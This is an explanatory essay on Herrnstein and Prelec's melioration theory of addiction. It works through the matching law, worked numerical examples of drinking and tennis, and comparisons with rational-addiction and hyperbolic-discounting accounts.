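# The primrose path to addiction: Herrnstein and Prelec's melioration theory

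## Melioration and why it can leave a chooser worse off

Melioration is a theory of how people and animals divide their behaviour among options they repeatedly face. The theory holds that a chooser gradually shifts towards whichever option is more rewarding at the moment, ignoring how this shift changes the options' later rewards. Richard Herrnstein, a psychologist at Harvard, developed it from experiments on pigeons. Drazen Prelec, who had studied with Herrnstein and trained in applied mathematics and psychology, helped turn it into an account of human bad habits. In 1992 the two published the essay "A Theory of Addiction".

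The puzzle behind that essay is that people become alcoholics without ever deciding to, even though they choose every drink. Herrnstein (1990), in *Rational Choice Theory*, wrote that "at no moment in life" does a person choose to be a glutton or an alcoholic. Such conditions develop gradually through a great many minor choices, many of them hardly blameworthy. The question is how choices that each look better than the alternative can add up to a way of life that the person would never have picked.

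Herrnstein and Prelec published most of their joint work on this question from 1991 to 1993. The publication list on MIT's *Behavioral Economics* page has a journal article and a book chapter from 1991, two chapters in the 1992 volume *Choice Over Time* (the addiction essay and one on melioration in general), and a 1993 paper with the economist George Loewenstein and William Vaughan, a researcher from Herrnstein's laboratory.

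### Distributed choice and the matching law

People usually accept a job or buy a house in a single decision. How much someone drinks over a year results from several hundred separate occasions, and the person may never have considered the total. Herrnstein and Prelec called this kind of pattern a distributed choice. Their examples in *Melioration* (1991) were how often someone exercises, how much a freelancer works, how fast a household saves and how much it spends on lottery tickets. They observed that people's complaints about their own choices cluster around matters like these. They also argued that such choices can be predictably poor by the person's own preferences, so calling them poor does not depend on an outsider's view of how people ought to live.

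The theory's starting point is a regularity from the animal laboratory. Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, described the experiment that Herrnstein had published in 1961. A hungry pigeon could peck at either of two keys. Each key had its own timer, which made food available after an interval of varying length, and the next peck on that key collected it. Herrnstein changed how often the timers made food available and recorded how the bird divided its pecks. If B₁ and B₂ are the rates of pecking on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ the rates at which the bird collects food from them, the result was

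B₁/B₂ = R₁/R₂.

This is the matching law. Rearranged, it becomes

R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂,

so each key returns the same amount of food per peck. Suppose a pigeon collects 60 rewards an hour from the left key and 20 from the right. It will peck the left key three times as often, say 3,000 times against 1,000, and on both keys it will get one reward for every 50 pecks.

By 1990 Herrnstein could cite several hundred experiments, mainly on animals but some on people, in which choice came close to this rule. Researchers have since found the same pattern in mice and monkeys (*Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*) and in fruit flies choosing between two odours (*Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*). The fit is seldom exact. Animals commonly "undermatch", taking the better option somewhat less often than the rule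 predicts.

The matching law describes behaviour once it has stabilised. Herrnstein and Vaughan proposed melioration in 1980 to explain how behaviour reaches that state. The chooser compares what each option has been returning on average, per unit of time or effort, and shifts towards the one that returns more. The shift may change the returns, for example by depleting a food source or reducing hunger. If the other option then becomes the better one, the chooser shifts back. The shifting stops when the options still in use have the same average return, or when the chooser uses only one option. The matching law holds in both cases.

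Economists ordinarily assume the rival rule, maximization. A maximizer picks the mix of options that yields the most overall, counting every effect on later yields. Prelec stressed that the two rules depend on different information. A meliorator needs the average return from each option, while a maximizer needs to know how the total would change if a little more behaviour went to one option, including any effect on the returns from the others. An animal that tracks the average return from each of the two keys and chooses by comparing them is therefore using the wrong numbers for getting the most food.

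### The tennis player

Herrnstein liked to explain the difference with a riddle about tennis. Your opponent is at the net, and you must either lob the ball over their head or hit a passing shot to one side. Both shots work better as a surprise, especially the lob. Herrnstein asked listeners to assume that the opponent doesn't think strategically and expects each shot according to how often you have played it lately. A lob wins the point with probability 0.9 when it is a complete surprise and 0.1 when the opponent fully expects it. For a passing shot, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3.

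Let p be the share of lobs. If the chances change in a straight line between those extremes, then

- a lob wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8p;
- a passing shot wins with probability 0.3 + 0.1p.

Nearly everyone who took up the riddle gave Herrnstein the same plan, which was to use whichever shot is working better and switch when the other overtakes it. This strategy is melioration. It settles where the two shots work equally well, at 0.9 − 0.8p = 0.3 + 0.1p, which gives p = 2/3. Each shot then wins about 0.37 of the time, so the player's overall success rate is also about 0.37.

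To find the best mix, weight each shot's success by how often the player uses it:

p(0.9 − 0.8p) + (1 − p)(0.3 + 0.1p) = 0.3 + 0.7p − 0.9p².

This expression peaks at p = 0.7/1.8, or about 0.39, where the player wins about 44% of the points. With the popular plan, the player therefore wins roughly seven fewer points in every hundred, about a sixth less than the maximum.

| Share of lobs | Lob wins | Passing shot wins | Player wins overall |
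|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.39 (best mix) | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 (melioration) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The second row shows why a meliorator cannot stay at the best mix. With 39 per cent lobs, lobs win 59 per cent of the time and passing shots only 34 per cent, so a player who compares the two shots will lob more. The lob is still ahead at 50 and 60 per cent, so the player keeps lobbing more, even though the overall rate of winning falls with each step. The player stops only at two thirds lobs, where the lob has lost its advantage. This poor mix is stable, because a player who overshoots to 80 per cent lobs will find the passing shot doing better and return to two thirds.

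At the best mix, turning one passing shot into a lob raises the chance of winning that point by 0.25. But it also makes the opponent a little readier for every other lob and a little less ready for every passing shot, which lowers the expected number of points won on those shots by a net 0.25. The gain and the loss cancel, which is why this mix is the best, but a meliorator takes only the gain into account.

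Herrnstein reported that no one had ever spontaneously noticed the flaw in the popular plan, and that many people remained puzzled after he had shown them where the maximum was. He was describing conversations rather than an experiment, and what people say they would do on a court is weak evidence of what they do there. The riddle is more useful for showing that a sensible-sounding rule can do worse than the best rule, even with only two options and known odds.

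### Internalities

Economists use the word externality for an effect on other people that someone doesn't take into account when acting, such as smoke from a factory. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) adapted the word to a single person. An internality arises when someone ignores or underweighs how their own behaviour affects them. In the tennis riddle, the internality is the damage that each lob does to the player's later lobs.

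Herrnstein and Prelec illustrate this with a consumer who lives on hamburger and caviar and gets both free. Hamburger tastes the same however much of it the consumer has eaten lately. Caviar tastes better, but the consumer quickly tires of it. Because each helping of caviar makes the next less enjoyable, a maximizer rations it so that it always tastes better than hamburger. A meliorator eats caviar whenever he expects it to taste even slightly better, and continues until it tastes no better than hamburger. Since hamburger tastes the same as before, the meliorator then gets no more pleasure from an average meal than someone who has never had caviar.

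Prelec had analyzed a similar case in 1982, with money instead of food. Option A pays off with probability 0.03 on every trial. Option B has a 0.02 chance on every trial of making a reward available, which then stays available until the chooser next picks B. B, like caviar, is therefore more rewarding after it has been left alone for a while. The best policy is to take A twelve times and then B once, which earns 4.55 rewards per hundred choices. Someone who matches takes B so often that its average return falls to that of A, and earns 3.00 rewards per hundred choices, the same as someone who always picks A.

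Prelec also considered a chooser who works out on each trial which option has the better chance. This person alternates between A and B and earns 3.48. Melioration differs from taking the best option at each instant because a meliorator responds to how well each option has been doing on average, and in this example earns less as a result.

People do sometimes allow for such effects. Herrnstein and colleagues pointed out that some fast during the day to enjoy dinner more, or stay away from drugs for fear of addiction, and they conceded that melioration in its pure form is clearly inadequate as a general theory of human choice. They therefore treated it as one end of a scale. In their formal version of the caviar case there are two periods, and food now has a price. Caviar eaten in the first period, C₁, gives utility U₁ at once and also affects utility in the second period, U₂. The consumer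 buys first-period caviar up to the point where

∂U₁/∂C₁ + μ · ∂U₂/∂C₁ = λP,

with P the price of caviar and λ the value to the consumer of a little more money. The first term is the immediate pleasure of a little more caviar. The second is the internality, here a negative number, and μ is the weight that the consumer gives it. At μ = 1 the consumer counts the later loss in full and maximizes. At μ = 0 the term drops out, and the consumer meliorates and eats too much caviar.

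The same weight fits the tennis player. Shifting a small share of shots towards lobs has a direct effect of 0.6 − 0.9p, the lob's current lead, and an indirect effect of 0.1 − 0.9p through the opponent's expectations. A player who gives the indirect effect a weight of μ settles where

(0.6 − 0.9p) + μ(0.1 − 0.9p) = 0.

This gives lobs two thirds of the time when μ is 0 and 39 per cent of the time when μ is 1. A player who gives the indirect effect half its proper weight lobs about 48 per cent of the time and wins about 0.43 of the points, so in this example even partial attention to the internality recovers most of the loss.

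Herrnstein and colleagues allowed for several reasons why μ might fall below 1. A person may not know that the effect exists, or may know of it and not see what to do about it. A person may also understand it fully but give too little weight to a consequence because it lies in the future, a tendency that other theories of self-control treat as central. Maximizing is also harder than meliorating. A maximizer must know the current return on each option and the size of the internality, and combine the two correctly, whereas a meliorator needs only the current returns.

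Distributed choices make the second requirement especially hard to meet, because their returns depend on a long stretch of past behaviour. Herrnstein and colleagues used the example of evenings spent at the office. One more evening has almost no effect on a marriage or the quality of the work, so the person notices little on any given night. But many such evenings may do serious harm that a week of coming home early will not undo.

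Melioration and maximization lead to the same choices when those choices have no effect on later returns, because the internality is then zero and the weight a person gives it makes no difference. If someone is repeatedly offered $10 or $5, and the choice doesn't affect later offers, a meliorator and a maximizer will both take the $10 every time. Herrnstein concluded that when people or animals maximize in such settings, as they often do, the result doesn't favor either theory.

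Melioration and maximization can also lead to nearly the same choices when choices affect later returns. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* points out that matching is at or near the best a bird can do in experiments like the one of 1961, where food on both keys waits until the bird collects it. The experiment that gave rise to the matching law therefore could not show whether pigeons meliorate or maximize. To separate the two, an experimenter has to build in an internality large enough that choosing the option with the higher current return leaves the subject worse off overall.

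## How melioration leads into addiction

The tennis player and the caviar eater both do worse than they could, but neither is worse off for having the tempting option. A player who never lobbed would win only 30% of the points, while the meliorator wins 37%, and the caviar eater is no worse off than someone who has never had caviar. But alcoholics are often much worse off than if they had never had a drink. To explain addiction, Herrnstein and Prelec had to show how melioration could leave people worse off than if they had never had the tempting option.

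Herrnstein and Prelec set out a model of this in a 1989 working paper, and Herrnstein summarised it the following year. The model reduces a person's options to an addictive good and everything else. It defines addiction by behaviour. A good is addictive if a meliorator who can get it ends up worse off than someone who cannot, so taking the option away makes the person better off. Herrnstein thought this was a familiar fact of life that rational choice theory has trouble explaining, since a maximizer can leave a bad option alone.

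### Why use rises as the drug gets worse

The model has to assume that repeated use of a drug lowers the future value of both the drug and the activities that compete with it. Gene Heyman, a psychologist who had studied matching in pigeons with Herrnstein, became the main developer of the theory after 1992. In *Resolving the contradictions of addiction* (1996), he applied these two assumptions to drugs in general.

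Tolerance usually causes the first effect, as the body adapts and the same dose does less. The second effect has several possible causes. Herrnstein suggested that the brain changes that cause tolerance may also spoil other pleasures. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction*, added lost jobs, trouble with the law and disapproval from family and friends. He described his own version of the theory as "identical in form" to Herrnstein and Prelec's.

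A small example shows how the two assumptions work together. Its numbers are purely illustrative and come from neither Herrnstein and Prelec nor Heyman. Suppose that someone chooses each evening between drinking and doing something else, and that only the last ten evenings affect how enjoyable the next one is. Let x be the share of those ten evenings that the person spent drinking. Then

- an evening of drinking is worth 10 − 6x;
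- a sober evening is worth 8 − 7x.

| Drinking evenings in the last ten | Next evening, if drinking | Next evening, if sober | Lead of drinking | Average per evening at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Drinking is the better choice in every row, so a meliorator drinks every evening. The first four evenings are worth 10, 9.4, 8.8 and 8.2, all more than a sober evening was worth before the drinking began. The fifth is worth less than that, at 7.6, but a sober evening is now worth only 5.2, so the person keeps drinking. After ten evenings x has reached 1, and every evening from then on is worth 4, half as much as a sober evening was worth at the start.

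On each evening drinking really was the more enjoyable option. Herrnstein and Prelec called this gradual, unplanned route into addiction a primrose path.

A person may drink more even as drinking becomes less enjoyable. According to Heyman, this happens because how often people do something depends on its value relative to the alternatives. In the example, drinking loses 6 points between abstinence and daily use, while sober evenings lose 7, so drinking's lead grows from 2 points to 3.

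As with evenings at the office, the internality is easy to overlook because it is spread over many evenings. For someone who has been sober for ten evenings, drinking on one evening brings a gain of 2. It then takes 0.7 off each of the next ten evenings if the person spends them sober, a total loss of 7. Each loss is much smaller than the gain, and a meliorator never adds up the losses.

Tolerance alone would not have this result. If sober evenings stayed at 8 however much the person drank, a meliorator would drink about one evening in three. At that rate drinking is also worth 8, so the person would be as well off as a teetotaller, as in the caviar case. In the tennis riddle, lobbing improves the alternative, so the meliorator is better off for having the lob. A meliorator who keeps using both options gets the same from each, so whether the tempting option helps or harms them depends on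 how it changes the value of the other. The second assumption therefore turns overuse into addiction.

The argument also applies to habits that do not involve a drug. Herrnstein and Prelec used overwork as an example, and Herrnstein and colleagues later repeated it. Long hours damage a workaholic's family life and friendships, which makes time away from work less attractive and work more attractive by comparison. They called it a paradox that the more harm the habit does, the more time the person is likely to give it. Herrnstein added that such people may enjoy work less than they used to and still prefer it to not working. He saw the same pattern in a stale romance, where the pleasure is long gone but the other relationships that might replace it have lapsed.

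### Why it is hard to stop

If the daily drinker in the example stops, the first sober evening is worth only 1, because the ten evenings before it were all drinking evenings. The following evenings are worth 1.7, 2.4, 3.1, 3.8, 4.5 and so on, rising by 0.7 each time. With continued drinking, each evening would have been worth 4.

| Sober evening | Worth | Worth if the person drank instead | Running total compared with never stopping |
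|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| 3rd | 2.4 | 5.2 | −6.9 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 6.4 | −8.0 |
| 6th | 4.5 | 7.0 | −7.5 |
| 8th | 5.9 | 8.2 | −4.4 |
| 10th | 7.3 | 9.4 | +1.5 |
| 11th | 8.0 | 10.0 | +5.5 |

The first five sober evenings are worse than the drinking life they replace. The person isn't better off overall until the tenth, and after that each evening is worth twice what it was before they stopped. Stopping is therefore better over any period longer than ten evenings, but the third column shows why a meliorator doesn't stop: drinking also becomes more rewarding as tolerance wears off. On the sixth evening, when sobriety first beats the old routine, a drink would make the evening worth 7 instead of 4.5. On the eleventh, with the damage fully repaired, drinking is still worth 2 more than abstaining, as it was at the beginning.

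A meliorator in this position relapses every time the drug is within reach. Herrnstein noted that treatment for addiction often consists of total prohibition, and his graph of the model suggests why. At the meliorator's resting point, the addictive good predominates and overall returns are low. Returns are higher with abstinence and highest with a little indulgence. But at that low level of use, the addictive good is far more rewarding than anything else, so a meliorator who tries to stay there will drift back to heavier use. Abstinence is easier because people who never indulge do not experience how good the drug is at low levels of use. In the drinking example, even occasional use lowers the average, so abstinence is also the best policy.

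Herrnstein wrote that addicts may know perfectly well how counterproductive their way of life is and still be helpless to escape it. It is easy to believe that they know, since anyone can see from the table that 8 is more than 4. It is harder to explain why knowing so often fails to help. Giving too little weight to the future would explain it, but melioration by itself does not describe how people weigh the near future against the distant one.

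### Thresholds and temporary shocks

In the example so far, everyone who can get the drug becomes addicted. Most people who drink do not, so at least some of them must face different values. Suppose that an evening of drinking is worth 6 − 2x, while a sober evening is still worth 8 − 7x. Drinking is less enjoyable at first than in the earlier example, but the pleasure fades more slowly. A person who hasn't been drinking prefers to stay sober, since a sober evening is worth 8 and an evening of drinking is worth 6. The two options are equal when x is 0.4, at 5.2 each. If x is below 0.4, sober evenings are better and the person drinks less and less until they stop. If x is above 0.4, drinking is better and the person drinks more and more until they drink every evening, and each evening is again worth 4.

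Two people with identical tastes can therefore end up in opposite states because of a temporary event in one of their lives. If a bereavement temporarily lowers the value of a sober evening by 3 points, drinking is ahead from the first evening, by 6 points to 5. If the effect lifts after three evenings, a sober evening is worth 5.9 and a drinking evening 5.4, so the person stops. If it lifts after five, a sober evening is worth 4.5 and a drinking evening 5.0, so the person keeps drinking even though the original cause has gone.

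The same threshold makes recovery easier. If something keeps a daily drinker of this kind away from alcohol for seven evenings, x falls to 0.3 and sober evenings become the better option without further help. For the drinker in the first example, even seventy evenings away from alcohol would make no difference once it was available again. A model of this form can fit both people who relapse repeatedly and people who stop for good, depending on the values they face. Observing either outcome therefore does little to confirm the theory unless someone has measured those values independently.

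Herrnstein also considered a tax on use. In his graph, the meliorator settles at a mixture of the two options. A tax that lowers the value of the addictive good moves that mixture closer to the best one, but not all the way. Paying people a bonus for choosing the alternative has a similar effect. He admitted that this was no more than common sense would suggest.

A measure that prevents new addictions may do nothing for existing ones, and a tax may hurt people who are already addicted. Suppose, using the first set of values in the drinking example, that a tax makes every evening of drinking worth 2.5 less. Someone who has not started drinking now compares 7.5 with 8 and stays sober. The daily drinker compares 1.5 with 1 and keeps drinking, but is worse off than before the tax. A bonus of 2.5 for each sober evening would deter the beginner equally well and leave the daily drinker at 4. Only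 a tax or bonus of more than 3 would persuade the daily drinker to stop.

### Local and global frames

Heyman's main addition to the theory concerns what people compare when they choose. His example is a dinner guest whose host keeps offering brandy. At each offer the guest would rather have the brandy than not, so he accepts until he is too drunk to take another. But brandy quickly loses its appeal for this guest and spoils everything else he does, and his family will disown him if he comes home drunk once more. If he considers the whole evening and its consequences, he refuses even the first glass.

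Heyman calls the guest's first way of choosing local, where a person compares one drink with no drink, and the second global, where the person compares whole combinations, such as thirty drinks, thirty refusals, or fifteen of each. Heyman drew a graph for each using the same underlying values, so a guest who chooses locally and one who chooses globally would agree about how much they would enjoy the next drink. But the local chooser accepts all thirty offers, and would go on accepting if the host continued, while the global chooser accepts none.

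In a second pair of graphs, the drug's benefits grow in proportion to use, while its costs grow with the square of use. Drug use also reduces the value of the alternatives. A person who chooses locally ends up taking the drug on about 80% of occasions, compared with about 18% for a person who chooses globally. Heyman emphasised that nothing in these graphs represents a weakened ability to refuse. The heavy user still responds to the values of the two options in the ordinary way, but those values have changed.

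The third pair has a different alternative that is highly valued and becomes more rewarding the more the person does it. Here the drug does not undermine the alternative, use stays moderate, and the local and global frames give almost the same result. The drinking example behaves similarly if sober evenings are always worth 9. A meliorator then drinks about one evening in six. The best rate, about one in twelve, would raise the average by only 0.04.

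This result depends on the alternative staying rewarding through periods of drug use, as a well-learned skill might. If playing music is rewarding only for someone who has practised a lot in the past fortnight, every evening of drinking makes it less rewarding. Heyman also pointed out that people differ in what their surroundings offer and in how well they can use it. On his account, whether someone's drug use escalates may depend largely on what else is in their life.

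Heyman argued in 1996 that addicts relapse when they shift from a global frame to a local one. In the first example, a recovered drinker who compares whole ways of life values sobriety at 8 and drinking at 4. If the same person considers only tonight, sobriety is still 8 but drinking is 10, so the person can relapse without any change in tastes. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, includes family, reputation and concern for the future among the considerations that favour the global frame.

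This account risks circularity. Heyman treats it as true by definition that people choose the better option, and he allows "better" to depend on the frame. Inferring a local frame because someone drank, or a global one because someone refused, does not explain either choice. Heyman acknowledged that his graphs do not specify how people decide. He thought it reasonable to suppose that most people choose locally most of the time and switch to a more global view for matters such as drugs or raising children. The idea becomes testable if an experimenter can change the frame and predict how choices will change.

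### Which activities people overdo and which they neglect

For most goods, Heyman observed, the local and global frames lead to similar amounts of consumption. He listed the properties that make drugs an exception:

- they can undermine the value of competing activities;
- people are slow to get their fill of them;
- they have few substitutes, if any;
- they intoxicate;
- their benefits come at once and their costs come later.

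An addictive good doesn't need all of these properties. Cigarettes do not intoxicate, but Heyman argued that until recently nothing else filled the same niche. The first two properties follow most directly from the model, and caviar has neither. The effect of the last property depends on the frame, since a person who looks only at the present choice sees the benefits and misses most of the drawbacks.

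Herrnstein and Prelec had already argued in 1991 that melioration also leads to the opposite mistake, in which people do too little of activities whose average returns rise the more often they do them. Exercise is the standard example, and Stillwell and Tunney (2012), in *Individuals’ insight into intrapersonal externalities*, pair it with addiction for this reason. Suppose that an evening on the sofa is always worth 5, and an evening's training is worth 3 + 6y, where y is the share of the last ten evenings spent training. Someone who trained every evening would be getting 9 an evening after ten evenings. But the first four sessions are worth 3, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.8, each less than an evening on the sofa, so a meliorator never starts training.

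A drinker who tries to stop faces the same difficulty. If s is the share of the last ten evenings spent sober, a sober evening in the first example is worth 1 + 7s. Sobriety, like training, is unrewarding at first and improves with repetition. But while the value of the sofa stays at 5, drinking becomes more attractive with each sober evening.

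## How the theory differs from rational addiction and from Ainslie's account

By 1992 there were several rival explanations of why people keep using a drug that is ruining their lives. According to *Four interpretations of addiction*, a short online summary of Herrnstein and Prelec's essay, they compared four pictures of the addict:

- **Disease:** addicts cannot help using the drug, just as other patients cannot help being ill.
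- **Rational self:** addicts are consumers who freely choose the drug.
- **Primrose path:** people slip into dependence through pleasant activities and do not notice until it is too late.
- **Divided self:** people hold inconsistent preferences, at the same time or in turn, and act against their own plans.

Herrnstein and Prelec's own theory, the primrose path, assumes that addicts choose, as do the theories that see the addict as rational or as divided. The three differ over what addicts take into account when they choose. The 1992 volume that included Herrnstein and Prelec's chapter, *Choice over time*, also contained a chapter on rational addiction by Gary Becker, Michael Grossman and Kevin Murphy, and one on self-control by the psychiatrist George Ainslie and Nick Haslam.

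### The rational addict

Becker and Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that even strong addictions are usually rational. They meant that addicts follow a consistent plan to maximize utility over their lives, taking into account how present use will affect their future.

In Becker and Murphy's model, past use builds up a stock of "consumption capital", which shrinks over time. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers the person's later utility and earnings. A rational consumer therefore responds to a full price, which is the market price plus the money value of this future harm. The stock can also make further use more attractive. They call a person potentially addicted to a good if using more of it now leads the person to use more later. This is more likely in people who care little about the future, because the future harm then adds less to the full price.

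Suppose such a person faces the choice in the drinking example, where an evening of drinking is again worth 10 − 6x and a sober evening 8 − 7x. The person knows both formulas and compares only two plans, drinking every evening and never drinking. The person also discounts exponentially, multiplying the value of an evening by the same factor for each evening of delay.

With a discount factor of 0.7, tomorrow counts for 70% as much as tonight, and the evening after counts for 49%. Drinking every evening is then worth about 2.1 more than never drinking, in units of tonight's enjoyment. This person starts drinking knowing that each evening will soon be worth 4 instead of 8.

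With a factor of 0.8, drinking is worth about 0.7 less than never drinking, so this person does not start. But if something has already made them a daily drinker, stopping is worth 2.5 less than carrying on because the worst sober evenings come first, so they would not quit. Any factor between about 0.79 and 0.84 gives this result. Someone with a factor of 0.9 would not start, and would quit at once if addicted.

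Becker and Murphy thought that temporary events, such as peer pressure in adolescence or the stress of fighting in Vietnam, could get rational people addicted in much this way. Critics had complained that rational addicts ought to be happy. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using the drug. Herrnstein and Prelec's definition of an addictive good implies that they would be happier if they were stopped.

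The two theories also predict different responses to news about the future. A rational addict who expects the price to rise next year will cut down now, because a smaller habit will then be cheaper to maintain. A pure meliorator has no reason to do so. Becker and Murphy cited an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. This is good evidence that many smokers consider distant harm, but not that they give it full weight. A partial meliorator, with μ between 0 and 1, would also respond to such a warning.

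Becker and Murphy's definition of rationality is weak because it puts no limit on how heavily a person may discount the future. They acknowledged that it formally covers someone who ignores the future altogether, and asked whether such a person should be called rational. In the drinking example, this person would behave exactly like a meliorator. But this person would also take a dollar today over a fortune next week, while a meliorator can wait for the fortune, because a meliorator overlooks only how present choices affect the returns from later ones.

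### Preferences that reverse

The rational addict's preferences are consistent over time. Herrnstein used a riddle about lottery prizes to argue that most people's preferences change as the prizes get closer. He asked people to imagine choosing between $100 tomorrow and $115 a week later, and a fair proportion took the $100. When he then offered $100 in 52 weeks or $115 in 53 weeks, most of those people switched to the $115, although the sums and the one-week wait between them were the same. As with the tennis riddle, these were informal observations.

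Exponential discounting cannot produce this switch, because a week's delay reduces value by the same proportion whenever it occurs. Someone who won't wait a week for an extra 15% must be discounting by more than 15% a week. Even at 15%, $140,000 in a year would be worth only $97.69 now, so this person should prefer $100 tomorrow, but everyone Herrnstein asked chose the $140,000.

Hyperbolic discounting fits all three answers. Value falls roughly in inverse proportion to delay, and a common formula is

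value = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. Take k = 0.25, with delay in weeks. Tomorrow's $100 is then worth about $97 now, and the $115 a week later about $89. A year away, the same prizes are worth $7.14 and $8.07, so the order reverses. The $140,000 is worth nearly $10,000.

As the year passes, a person with these values will go back to preferring the $100. Reversing a plan when only time has passed is called dynamic inconsistency. According to *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, such reversals are common in everyday life and in the laboratory. Earlier studies did not support the hyperbolic model's predictions of when reversals would occur, but those studies had overlooked the effect of reward size. The evidence that preferences reverse is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

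Both Herrnstein and Ainslie connected the hyperbola with the matching law. Much of the evidence for the hyperbola came from experiments in which animals chose between rewards with different delays. Researchers assumed that the animals were matching, and used the share of choices each reward received to work out how much its delay had reduced its value.

Despite this shared origin, melioration and hyperbolic discounting are different mistakes. A meliorator ignores the effect of a choice on later returns, even when it is almost immediate. A hyperbolic discounter can consider every such effect but gives too little weight to the delayed ones. Taking $100 does not change the value of any later prize, so melioration cannot explain the lottery reversal. Discounting is an equally poor explanation of the tennis player's mistake, because the harm from a lob comes within the next few points.

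### Bargaining with later selves

Ainslie built a theory of the person on these reversals and called it picoeconomics. In *The Dangers of Willpower*, Ainslie (1999) described each reward that a person pursues as creating an "interest", much like an interest group in politics. Two interests conflict when each is dominant at a different time. A dieter has this conflict because the diet is more attractive from a distance and ice cream is more attractive when it is close, whereas someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream does not.

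A person who expects a reversal has a reason to prevent it, and can do so by precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalise a later option. Pigeons can also learn to do this to some extent. In Ainslie's experiments, many learned to take a longer or more effortful route to a larger reward when the easy route passed a smaller, earlier reward that they would have chosen instead.

People can also bind themselves without outside help, by treating one choice as part of a series. Suppose the chooser with k = 0.25 can have $100 immediately or $115 a week later. Taken alone, the delayed $115 is worth $92 now, so the person takes the $100. But suppose the same offer will come ten times, four weeks apart, and the person must decide on all ten together. The ten immediate payments are now worth about $293 and the ten delayed ones about $299, so the person chooses to wait. Grouping the choices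 would not change an exponential discounter's decision.

But the person does not have to decide on all ten together. Each time, they can take the $100 and resolve to wait on the other occasions. Ainslie compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the players do best over time if they all cooperate, but each can gain by defecting in a single round. Here the players are the same person at different times. They keep cooperating because each choice serves as a test case for later ones. A dieter who eats one piece of candy has less reason to expect to resist the next, and this loss of confidence can matter far more than the calories.

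In Ainslie's view, willpower consists of personal rules backed by this threat. A rule works best where there is a clear line, such as the one between some heroin and none. Dieters have no such line, so they must keep making judgement calls and can always find an exception. Rules also make lapses more damaging, because someone who relies on a rule of never drinking may stop trying to abstain after one drink. In melioration theory, by contrast, people relapse because drinking becomes more enjoyable while they abstain.

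### Always quitting tomorrow

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, applied a simpler form of dynamic inconsistency to addiction. If u₀ is the utility of the present period and u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities of later ones, the person maximizes

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Here δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor. When β is below 1, it reduces the value of everything in the future. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such preferences present-biased.

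In the drinking example, let δ be 0.9 and β be 0.6. For someone who has been sober for ten evenings, one drink still brings a gain of 2 and a later loss of 7. This person counts the later loss as only 2.46, but that is more than the gain, so they refuse. However, five evenings of the bereavement described earlier, which made sober evenings less enjoyable, would be enough to start a habit. Once the bereavement lifted, the immediate gain from a drink would be 2.5, slightly more than the later loss as the person counts it.

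After ten evenings of drinking, quitting tonight is worth 5.4 more to this person than never quitting. But quitting tomorrow is worth 6.0 more than never quitting, so they have a drink and plan to stop tomorrow. The next evening the comparison is the same, and they put it off again.

| Chooser | Starts drinking? | Once drinking every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Meliorator | Yes, without considering the effects | Continues, and never plans to quit |
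| Exponential, 0.7 per evening | Yes, knowingly | Continues by choice |
| Exponential, 0.8 per evening | No | Continues by choice |
| Exponential, 0.9 per evening | No | Quits at once |
| Present-biased, 0.9 per evening and β = 0.6 | No | Plans each evening to quit the next |

Only the last chooser wants to stop but fails to, and a temporary restraint would help this person. For the first six sober evenings, the person is tempted to have one more drink and return to sobriety the next day. By the seventh, drinking's lead has fallen to 2.4, which is less than the loss of 2.46, so the person can stay sober without the restraint. The meliorator would relapse as soon as the restraint ended.

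### Can the primrose path explain an addict's dread?

Ainslie accepted that a person could stumble innocently into addiction along the primrose path. He objected that this does not explain why an addict later looks ahead with apprehension to "a behavior that he knows he will regret", or why some addicts take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. Someone who expects to want a drink tonight, and is content to want it, has no reason to take disulfiram this morning.

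Ainslie treated people on the primrose path as maximizers with mistaken expectations, but in Herrnstein and Prelec's theory they don't maximize. Ainslie's objection about dread still applies, because meliorators compare current returns and don't forecast later choices that they might dread.

Herrnstein and colleagues had already offered the basis for a reply in 1993, when they divided the causes of melioration into cognitive ones, such as failing to notice an internality, and motivational ones. When the cause is motivational, people understand the harm but find the immediate reward irresistible. A workaholic, for instance, may know that the long hours are a mistake. The main motivational cause they discussed was excessive discounting of the future, although their experiments suggested that motivation played only a small part.

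This reply explains how people can knowingly harm themselves, but not why they would restrain themselves in advance. If addicts discount heavily at a constant rate, they are like the drinker with a factor of 0.8, who knows the costs and has no wish to stop. To want disulfiram, a person must give the harm from drinking more weight when planning than when the drink is available. The weight μ in the 1993 formula applies only to the choice the person is making now. Extending it to plans for later choices could produce this conflict between plan and choice, but the explanation would then depend on the preference reversal central to Ainslie's theory.

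Herrnstein had no reason to reject that addition, since he accepted hyperbolic discounting. The objection therefore counts against melioration as a complete theory of addiction, but not as part of an explanation. Herrnstein and colleagues suggested that melioration could be seen as a form of picoeconomics in which a person's responses compete for time, instead of successive selves competing for control.

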